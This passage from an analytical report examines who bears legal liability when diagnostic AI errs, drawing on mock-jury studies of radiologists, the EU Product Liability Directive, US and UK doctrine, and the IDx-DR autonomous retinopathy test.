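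Under these rules, the safest way for doctors to use AI is therefore to confirm what they already do, as Radiology Business noted. A system that recommends only what the doctor would have done anyway cannot improve her decisions. Price and colleagues expected the rules to change. According to MedTech Dive, they thought AI might eventually become part of the standard of care. HealthExec reports that they also predicted doctors would be able to cite AI advice to defend non-standard care well before anyone held them liable for rejecting such advice.

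The table concerns treatment, but it can be adapted to scans by using what a competent radiologist would have reported as the standard. If most competent radiologists would have seen the man's bleed, the one who missed it was in breach whether or not the software had flagged it. If most would have missed it too, the flag was in effect non-standard advice, and under the 2019 analysis she would not be liable for rejecting it.

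### Testing the table on possible jurors

Tobia and colleagues tested the chemotherapy example in March 2020 with 1,356 American adults. Each read one version, in which the dose was either 900 mg (standard) or 4,500 mg every three weeks. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who stood in for court-appointed experts.

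| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Participants in every group thought worse of a doctor who rejected standard advice than of one who followed it, as Price and colleagues would have predicted. The last two rows are more surprising. A doctor who rejected non-standard advice gave standard care, which should have protected her, but participants rated her about the same as a doctor who followed the advice, and slightly lower in 2020.

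Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three of their groups consider both custom and the AI's advice. But the German doctors may simply have favoured whoever followed the AI, which fits their ratings about as well, since they rated following non-standard advice as highly as following standard advice. That should worry a doctor who overrules such a system in a country where experts largely decide the case. However, these 248 doctors came from four university hospitals and probably had less experience of giving evidence than real court experts.

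The penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank among Americans, from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. The two studies recruited participants through different companies, so public opinion may not have changed that much. The pattern seems more stable than the size of the effect, and a rating of 5 out of 7 does not show what verdict a jury would reach.

### What courts have decided

Courts have given little guidance on AI and diagnosis since 2019. Bettelheim reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) that experts know of few precedents in fields like radiology. Richard Anderson, who runs the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, had seen almost no lawsuits about AI by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

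Two American courts ruled in 2026 in cases involving medical AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, an Arabic newspaper article on who is responsible when medical AI comes to court. One case concerned TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's nose and sinuses. Two patients had strokes after injuries to the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and one of them claims TruDi gave her surgeon the wrong position. The manufacturer, Acclarent, had added AI features in 2021, and its owner says there is no evidence that they contributed to the injuries. In September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute about blacked-out parts of documents. The other ruling, in March, partly granted a request for documents from the insurer UnitedHealth about an algorithm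 that the plaintiffs say it used to stop paying for patients' care.

Neither court decided whether anyone was at fault, and neither case was about a diagnosis. But access to such documents could matter a great deal in a diagnostic case. A patient who learns that the company knew its software missed small bleeds can sue the company, and a radiologist can use the same evidence to show that she had no warning. According to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers Britain and Ireland, courts seemed reluctant in the past to hold developers of healthcare software liable.

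### A bleed and a tumour that the AI had flagged

With so few judgments to study, researchers have turned to mock jurors. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. In one story, read by 652 people, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that led to irreversible damage. In the other, read by 682, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly divided each set of readers into five groups, which differed only in what they read about AI. Everyone then decided whether the radiologist had met her duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

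| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Even without AI, more than half of the mock jurors found against the radiologist in both stories. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, the share rose by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer. When the AI had missed it too, the share was little or no lower, and the difference could easily be chance. The AI's miss did little to help her unless the jurors also learned how seldom it missed a bleed.

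In the bleed case, when jurors learned that half the AI's flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell by 24 percentage points, to roughly where it would have been without AI. In the cancer case it fell by less than six points. With about 136 people in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that reminding jurors that the AI is imperfect makes them more forgiving of human error, and that the outcomes may have seemed more serious in one case than in the other.

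Jurors reasonably took a flag less seriously once they knew how often flags were wrong. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, that people tend to think AI is more accurate than it is. But the 50% figure can also make a flag seem less informative than it is. If half of all flags are correct, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed before anyone looks at it. The chance for an ordinary scan is much lower, so the flag is still a strong reason to look carefully.

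Lawyers could also present the same software in different ways. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the system finds 19 of them but also flags 19 healthy brains. The patient's lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that the software classifies 98% of scans correctly and catches 95% of bleeds. The radiologist's lawyer could also truthfully say that half its alarms are false. A court that allows one of these figures should probably allow the others, with an expert to explain them.

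### Reading the scan twice

How a hospital arranges the reading of a scan also affects how jurors judge the radiologist. In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues reported in Nature Health on 282 mock jurors who considered a similar brain bleed case. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, which has the same facts as that of the man with the stroke. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's help, compared with 53% when she had read it twice, before and after seeing the AI's result.

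The difference of about 22 points is too large to put down to chance. In the earlier experiment, 56% found against the radiologist who used no AI, so a rough comparison suggests that reading twice undid most of the damage the flag had done. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The point about deference doesn't fit this case very well, because the radiologist reported no bleed when the AI had flagged one. Perhaps jurors thought that someone who looked twice had taken more care.

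A second reading takes time and, as Everett and colleagues' trial suggested, the order of readings that looks best in court may not be the most accurate. The mock-jury experiment also did not test what jurors would think if the AI had missed the bleed too. Still, if a hospital records both readings, the radiologist and the patient will both have evidence of whether the radiologist exercised her own judgement.

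### How far mock jurors can stand in for courts

These participants read a short story and then answered a survey. They heard no witnesses, and nobody cross-examined an expert about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, which would be the central question in a trial. Tobia and colleagues note that jurors would normally hear one expert who favoured taking the AI's advice and one who opposed it, and nobody yet knows whether hearing both would strengthen or weaken the effect of a flag.

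Real juries also deliberate, which could make the effect larger. If twelve jurors decided independently at the rates in the brain bleed story, a majority would initially side with the patient in 92% of juries when the AI had flagged the bleed and in 56% when there was no AI. Deliberation might strengthen that majority, or a persuasive juror might break it up. The mock jurors also considered only breach, so the surveys don't measure how often a patient would win a claim in which causation was in doubt.

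The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of an effect than of the odds of losing a case. The direction matters even if few cases go to trial, because a lawyer who expects jurors to hold a dismissed AI flag against the doctor will ask for a larger settlement. The results are much less useful for countries where judges decide negligence claims without a jury. The nearest thing to evidence for those countries is Tacconelli and colleagues' study of German doctors, who considered a dose of chemotherapy rather than a scan.

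### Accountability or a moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Smith and colleagues apply to doctors. It protects the technology and the organisations behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

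Researchers at Johns Hopkins made a similar argument about medicine in JAMA Health Forum in 2025. They wrote that because people think doctors control how the technology is used, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". According to Bettelheim, they noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology.

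The mock-jury experiments fit this argument but do not establish it. Participants judged only the radiologist and could not hold the hospital or the developer responsible. The results show that a flag increases the blame she receives, but not that anyone else receives less. A real patient can often sue the hospital as well, and the radiologist's employer may have to pay for her negligence in any case.

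Some of the extra blame seems fair. A flag gives a radiologist a reason to look again, and she is answerable for how she responds to it. If she dismissed it in two seconds, she took less care than a radiologist who missed the same bleed with no warning, and a jury should be able to consider that. If she looked carefully, found the mark ambiguous and recorded why she disagreed, the flag adds little to the case against her.

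Jurors may wrongly treat the flag as proof that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. Software can detect patterns that radiologists cannot, and jurors also know the outcome. To test whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, the man's scan could be mixed with others and shown to several radiologists who knew nothing about the lawsuit. If most of them missed the bleed, the radiologist in the case could hardly have been careless for not seeing it, although she might still have been careless in how she responded to the flag. An expert who already knows where the bleed is cannot provide the same evidence.

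The blame is more clearly misplaced when it is for things other people controlled. The radiologist did not set the system's threshold, decide how many scans she had to read in an hour or choose software whose alarms are wrong half the time. If she dismissed the flag because the previous ten had been false, the managers who tolerated the false alarms are at least partly responsible.

### Deferring to the flag or ordering another test

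*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common cause of stress, affecting over half of them. The same article reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer may be able to find a flag three years after a radiologist dismissed it.

A radiologist can protect herself by agreeing with the AI or by ordering another test. Bernstein worries that AI may encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to avoid being sued. Suppose a radiologist examines 1,000 scans flagged by AI and thinks each has a 1% chance of showing a real abnormality. If she dismisses them all, about ten patients will come to harm. If all ten sued and verdicts followed the percentages in the brain bleed story, she would lose about seven cases, compared with about six without AI. She could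 avoid all ten lawsuits by ordering another scan for every patient, but about 990 of those scans would be unnecessary.

In this example, the AI adds only one or two lost cases per 1,000 decisions. But the radiologist loses almost nothing by ordering another scan, while patients bear the anxiety and they or their insurers pay for the scan. She also knows from the flags exactly which scans could later embarrass her. Some of the repeat scans would be good medicine, since a 1% chance of a brain bleed may well justify another look. It is hard for others to tell which tests a doctor ordered for the patient's sake, and the doctor may not always know either.

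A radiologist who agrees with a false alarm can cause worse harm than an unnecessary scan. If the man's stroke had come from a clot and the radiologist had reported a bleed to be safe, his doctors would have withheld the drug that might have saved part of his brain. The mock-jury studies of scans tested only missed abnormalities, so they don't show how jurors would treat her in that case. Tobia and colleagues' results suggest that jurors might be lenient, because participants gave the two highest ratings to doctors who had followed AI advice that turned out to be wrong for the patient.

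This legal incentive adds to the automation bias that already leads doctors to accept wrong advice. But *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* points out that AI could reduce claims by catching missed diagnoses before the radiologist signs her report. A doctor might then face fewer claims over her career but find the remaining ones harder to defend.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect doctors who decline to follow an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such a law would weaken the incentive to defer, but if it protected every refusal, it would cover the radiologist who dismissed the flag in two seconds. Protecting only doctors who looked again and recorded a reason would be better, and is close to what mock jurors already seem to reward. Bettelheim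 and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that the association also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require a particular AI product to answer for harmful errors that result. That seems fair for errors the doctor had no reasonable way of catching.

In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen argue that existing negligence rules give people poor incentives to use medical AI safely, partly because a system can perform very differently from one place to another. A radiologist can do little about that, but a hospital can test the software on its own patients and monitor the results. Price and Cohen would therefore make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur within them, which lawyers call enterprise liability. The patient would still have to prove negligence, but would not have to work out which employee to sue. Hospitals would need information about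 the software to adapt and monitor it, so if a developer kept that information secret, the liability would shift to the developer.

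## The EU Product Liability Directive: making developers pay for defects

A patient who cannot prove that her doctor was negligent may still have a claim against the company that made the diagnostic software. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, so she does not have to show that anyone was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product.

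The new Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states. Tools already on sale by then stay under the old rules. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years.

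Each country also has to pass its own law, and many are late. In early November 2026, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished (*Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). Twelve more countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The count seems to leave out Germany's new Act, which appeared in the official gazette on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Ireland's government had promised to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Courts generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company without a national law, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

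### Who counts as a manufacturer

Software is a product under the Directive whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. If a researcher posts a free, open-source nodule detector online and a company builds it into a product for sale, the company is liable for defects in it, not the researcher.

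The patient can sue the manufacturer and also the maker of a defective component, such as the company that supplied the underlying model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's official representative. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. When several companies are liable, she can claim the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. This partly solves the problem of many hands, at least among companies.

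The Directive does not cover services, so a claim against a radiologist for misreading a scan depends on national negligence law. A claim against the radiologist's hospital usually does too. But a hospital that develops its own tool counts as a manufacturer, and so may one that substantially modifies a tool without the manufacturer's agreement. Retraining a purchased detector on local scans could be such a modification if it creates a new risk.

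### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts base the expected level of safety on what the public at large may expect, not on the hopes of the particular patient. They consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable uses and the safety rules that apply to it. Matheson points out that regulatory approval helps the manufacturer's case but does not rule out a defect.

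A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company cannot avoid liability by listing everything that might go wrong. As under the AI Act, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as when a machine operator loses concentration.

If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider its failure to do so when deciding whether it is defective. The Product Liability Directive gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a tumour detector seems similar. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

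Manufacturers have a defence if a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose it if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and its detector starts to miss faint nodules. If the manufacturer could have fixed this with an update but never sent one, it cannot argue that the defect arose later. It probably has a defence if it sent the update and the hospital failed to install it.

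Unlike Matthias, who excuses the maker of a learning machine, the European Parliament and Council state in the Directive's preamble that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer chose to sell an unpredictable machine, which seems a fair reason to make it pay, even if it is not a reason to blame it.

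One defence still resembles a test of fault. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. It might try this after one of the strange errors that Herrmann and colleagues describe. The defence should fail if tests on more varied scans would have exposed the weakness, even if the company never thought to run them. Countries may withdraw the defence for certain kinds of product.

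### One missed tumour, two claims

Suppose a woman has a mammogram in Germany in 2028. The hospital's AI tool, which went on sale in 2027 after passing the required assessment, marks nothing, and the radiologist, who has come to trust it, reports the scan as clear. Eighteen months later the woman learns that she has breast cancer that has spread, and that the tumour is visible on the 2028 scan.

| | Claim against the manufacturer | Claim against the radiologist or hospital |
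|---|---|---|
| Law | The Directive, through Germany's new Act | German negligence law |
| What went wrong | The tool was defective, whether or not anyone was careless | The radiologist fell below the standard of care |
| Causation | The defect led to the missed diagnosis, and the delay harmed her | The carelessness led to the missed diagnosis, and the delay harmed her |
| Help with proof | Disclosure of evidence, and presumptions of defect and causation | Whatever German law already provides |

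A defect may be hard to prove. If the manufacturer stated that its tool finds 90% of cancers, it misses one in ten, and hers may have been one of those. If a 90% detection rate is as much safety as the public can expect, the tool was not defective, even though it missed her cancer. This standard is close to Simpson and Müller's tolerance level. However, they would hold the company responsible even for harm within the tolerated rate, whereas the Directive makes it pay only for harm caused by defects.

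The stated error rate is only a kind of warning, so it does not settle whether the tool is defective. A court could decide that 90% is too low for a tool that reassures doctors, or it could give great weight to the comparison with a smoke alarm. The rules are too new for courts to have decided such a case.

She could also try to show that the tool did worse than its manufacturer claimed. If it missed four of her hospital's last 20 cancers, that is twice the expected number, but a tool that really finds 90% would miss four or more about 13% of the time. If it missed 40 of 200, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. A tool can also match its claimed average but do much worse for some women. If it finds 60% of cancers in women with dense breasts and 97.5% in other women, it finds 90% overall when women with dense breasts account for a fifth of the cancers. If she has dense breasts and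 the manufacturer published only the overall figure, her case is much stronger.

She is unlikely to have such figures at the start. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and safety authorities, A&O Shearman reports. The hospital's records could be crucial. The Directive gives her three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But the AI Act only requires the hospital to keep logs for six months, so it may have deleted them before she sues.

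### When a court presumes the missing facts

The court must presume that the tool was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence or if there was an obvious malfunction, such as a bottle exploding in normal use. A missed tumour probably does not count as an obvious malfunction when everyone expects the tool to miss some.

A third ground for presuming a defect is the breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the woman suffered. If a manufacturer ignored its duty under Article 14 of the AI Act to make effective human oversight possible, a court might presume that its product was defective. The tool in her case went on sale too early for that duty to apply.

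The most important presumption for black-box systems applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts consider factors such as the use of machine learning and whether the product is an innovative medical device. The woman then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their versions, which makes the presumption easier to obtain. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

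The presumptions help less with the error rate, because the court may know exactly how often the tool fails and still have to judge whether it is safe enough.

Causation is also hard to prove if her evidence is statistical. Suppose she proves that the tool missed 40 of 200 cancers when a sound one would have missed 20. A sound tool would have missed about half of those 40 cancers anyway, so the chance that the defect caused her missed diagnosis is only about even. The court can presume causation if the damage is typical of the defect, which may overcome this difficulty. She also has to show that the delay mattered. If earlier treatment would have saved only three in ten women like her, she will struggle to prove this against either defendant.

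The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the radiologist, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. But if the radiologist would have missed the tumour even without the tool, the defect did not cause the harm.

Both claims can fail. A court might decide that the radiologist reasonably relied on a good tool and that the tool's error rate was tolerable. The woman would then have suffered an avoidable injury for which nobody was liable.

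### What German companies objected to

German companies had complained about the new rules before the Act passed. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce said the government's draft went further than EU law required and did too little to protect trade secrets. He warned of higher prices and harm to Germany as a business location, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). Parliament later added an expert review procedure to protect trade secrets.

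Manufacturers will pass some of the cost of claims on to hospitals, so the objection about prices is partly right. But the injuries cost money whoever pays for them, and without liability the injured patients bear more of that cost. The manufacturer is also better placed than any patient to reduce the number of errors.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. Under it, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The Commission had also said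 that it foresaw no agreement on the text.

Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Neither argument fully fits the case of an injured patient, because the AI Act does not compensate her and the new product liability rules already treat a defective diagnostic tool much like a defective charger.

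The withdrawal matters more for her claim against the radiologist or the hospital, because product liability law does not help her prove their negligence. It also matters for people who suffer discrimination or a loss of privacy without any physical injury, since those harms alone do not give rise to a product claim. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discusses these gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build an AI system in an interview by Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

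Countries can fill the gap themselves. An Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets people harmed by an AI system obtain disclosure of evidence, benefit from a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Patients elsewhere have only their own country's negligence rules, so the same careless use of a tool may be easier to prove in one country than in another.

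### Britain and the "liability sink"

Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive. In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors who face negligence claims, warned that clinicians may become a "liability sink" for AI errors. It called for AI to be treated as a product under the Act. On 8 October the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed that software and AI systems should count as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and a final report is expected late in 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The government would then decide whether to legislate.

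Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU Directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, so a patient in Belfast could gain a claim that a patient in Liverpool lacks. Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress towards adoption in Northern Ireland by September.

The Medical Protection Society's proposal would help doctors, but probably less than they hope. A patient could still sue her doctor for negligence. She would have good reason to if the tool's errors were within its stated error rate, because her claim against the developer might then fail. The change would most help doctors whose tools are clearly defective.

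### The American doctor as learned intermediary

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most states follow, the maker of a prescription drug or device fulfils its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, and does not have to warn the patient as well. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. Because the rule concerns warnings, it does not necessarily defeat a claim that the product's design was faulty.

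This rule works better for drugs than for diagnostic software. A doctor who knows that a drug can cause bleeding can avoid giving it to a patient who bleeds easily. But knowing that a tool misses one cancer in ten doesn't tell a radiologist which scans it has misread. If the manufacturer tells her which tumours it tends to miss, she can act much more like the intermediary the rule assumes.

Contracts can also shift responsibility towards doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In the EU, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured patient.

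On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the association's argument that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of the technology's development and use is outside their control.

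In November the association went further and asked for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The words "as intended" could weaken the shield, because the manufacturer writes the instructions. If these require the doctor to verify every result, a doctor who relied on a wrong one did not use the product as intended and would not be protected. A broader shield might leave the patient with nobody to sue if the developer could still argue that the doctor made the decision. The association wants responsibility to fall on manufacturers and vendors, so product liability law would need to change along with the rules for doctors. A few developers accept liability voluntarily, but a patient cannot count on that.

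AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is resisting related proposals for regulation. Bettelheim reports that it wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its present approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers to do the monitoring because flaws in a black-box system are hard to identify. But a developer often does not know which patients later turned out to have cancer, so effective monitoring needs the hospital's records as well as the developer's knowledge of the system.

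### Money without an explanation

Strict liability suits cases in which a careful company sells a product that turns out to be defective. The patient can be compensated without anyone having to claim that an engineer deserves blame. But the Directive makes this possible partly by allowing courts to decide a case without an explanation of what went wrong. The woman with breast cancer could win because proof was too difficult, and still never learn why the tool missed her tumour. A company that refused to disclose its evidence might lose the case without ever revealing it.

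A payment also doesn't give the patient an apology or an explanation. Kiener thinks injured people want someone to owe them an explanation, and the radiologist and the hospital still owe her one even if the manufacturer pays. But their lawyers may advise them to say little, because the manufacturer could try to recover some of the money from them.

A no-fault fund could also pay her. Such funds compensate injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was negligent or any product was defective. The directive leaves countries free to run these schemes and mentions existing ones for injuries caused by drugs that were not defective. It also allows funds, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products who have nobody to claim from. At the German hearing, the national consumer federation favoured a fund without state money if future cases showed a need for one.

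A compensation fund could cover harm from errors within a tool's stated error rate, which strict liability may leave uncompensated. Suppose a tool helps read a million mammograms, 6,000 of which show cancer, and misses 600 of those cancers. If radiologists catch half of the missed cancers, and earlier diagnosis would have prevented serious harm in a third of the rest, 100 women would qualify. Paying each of them €100,000 would cost €10 million, or €10 per mammogram. The fund would still need medical experts to decide which women would have become just as ill without the delay.

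A fund only for AI errors would be hard to justify to a woman whose tumour a radiologist had missed without software. New Zealand avoids this problem by compensating injuries from medical treatment generally, without proof of fault, and largely barring lawsuits for compensation in return. But developers have less reason to prevent errors if somebody else always pays. Contributions could rise with a tool's error rate, or the fund could recover its costs from the makers of defective products. State health bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France already pay some claims and then seek reimbursement from manufacturers, according to Legal 500.

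Doctors might speak more openly to patients who had no reason to sue them, but a fund would not in itself require this. Its rules could require the hospital and the developer to give the patient a written account of what went wrong before the fund closes her claim.

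## Diagnosis without a doctor's decision: the autonomous eye test

In the cases so far, a doctor could in principle have overruled the software before it harmed anyone. An autonomous diagnostic system removes that step. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in April 2018. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage that diabetes does to the retina at the back of the eye. This damage is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

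### From photograph to referral

The test takes place in a family doctor's practice. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and within seconds one algorithm checks whether the four pictures are clear and show the right part of the retina. If not, the operator tries again, and after three failures the software recommends drops that widen the pupils. A second algorithm then uses separate detectors to look for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines what they find into a single result.

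If the result is "more than mild" retinopathy, the practice refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it is negative, the patient should come back for another test in a year. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes how the software sends the result straight to the patient's health record, with no specialist reading the pictures.

A specialist examines everyone who tests positive, so a false alarm usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary visit. But nobody looks at the eye images of a patient who tests negative. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the system as a way of finding people who need a specialist, not as a source of final diagnoses. That description fits positive results, but a negative result is in effect final until the next test.

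### The trial behind the authorisation

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites on people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Existing staff operated it after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scans of retinal thickness, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the images. Of the 900 people enrolled, 819 had complete results.

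| | More than mild retinopathy, according to the reading centre | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| **AI positive** | 173 | 65 |
| **AI negative** | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the system's sensitivity was 87.2%, above the target of 85%. Its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7%, above the target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target.

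About one in 23 of the people who tested negative had the disease. The share should be lower in an ordinary practice, because the researchers recruited extra people at higher risk. The missed cases were mostly less serious. Of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, the system missed one. When the researchers also counted disease that showed only on the thickness scans, the system missed four of 51.

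An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues think the figure fell partly because practice staff took poorer pictures than professionals, and partly because the reading centre examined more of the retina than the software did. They also report that ophthalmologists in earlier studies found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases when they examined eyes directly. Those studies involved other patients, so the comparison is rough. Michael Abràmoff, the lead author, founded the company.

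The system checks for only one disease. It did not flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration, two other diseases that can cause blindness. A specialist looking at the same pictures might have noticed these signs.

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed the system. The FDA cleared a competing eye test, EyeArt, in 2020. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report validation studies of a third test, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients. Digital Diagnostics has funded a study of a newer version of its own system with a cheaper handheld camera, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

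### What the maker has promised

Slides from CalTRC (2024), apparently from a lecture by Abràmoff, divide medical AI into two kinds. With assistive AI, the clinician makes the medical decision and is liable for it. With autonomous AI, the "computer" makes the decision, and the slides assign liability to the "AI creator". This division is reasonable for an eye test, because a family doctor usually can't read a photograph of the retina and so can't check the result.

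It is less clear what the company has agreed to pay for. In an interview published by Digital Diagnostics, Abràmoff lists liability among the concerns that the company's ethical framework addresses, but he makes no specific commitment. In *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, the company welcomes the American Medical Association's view that autonomous systems carry "the responsibility to manage issues of liability". Managing liability could mean paying every injured patient, or just buying insurance and writing careful contracts.

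*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports more specifically that the manufacturer assumes contractual liability in place of the clinicians, and calls this an "exceptional arrangement". But a contract with a clinic does not necessarily give the patient any rights. It may only require the company to reimburse the clinic if the patient sues it and wins.

The promise presumably covers only authorised use, which means testing adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A clinic that tested a teenager or ignored a positive result probably could not expect the company to pay. The promise might not cover a missed glaucoma either, since the software does not test for it.

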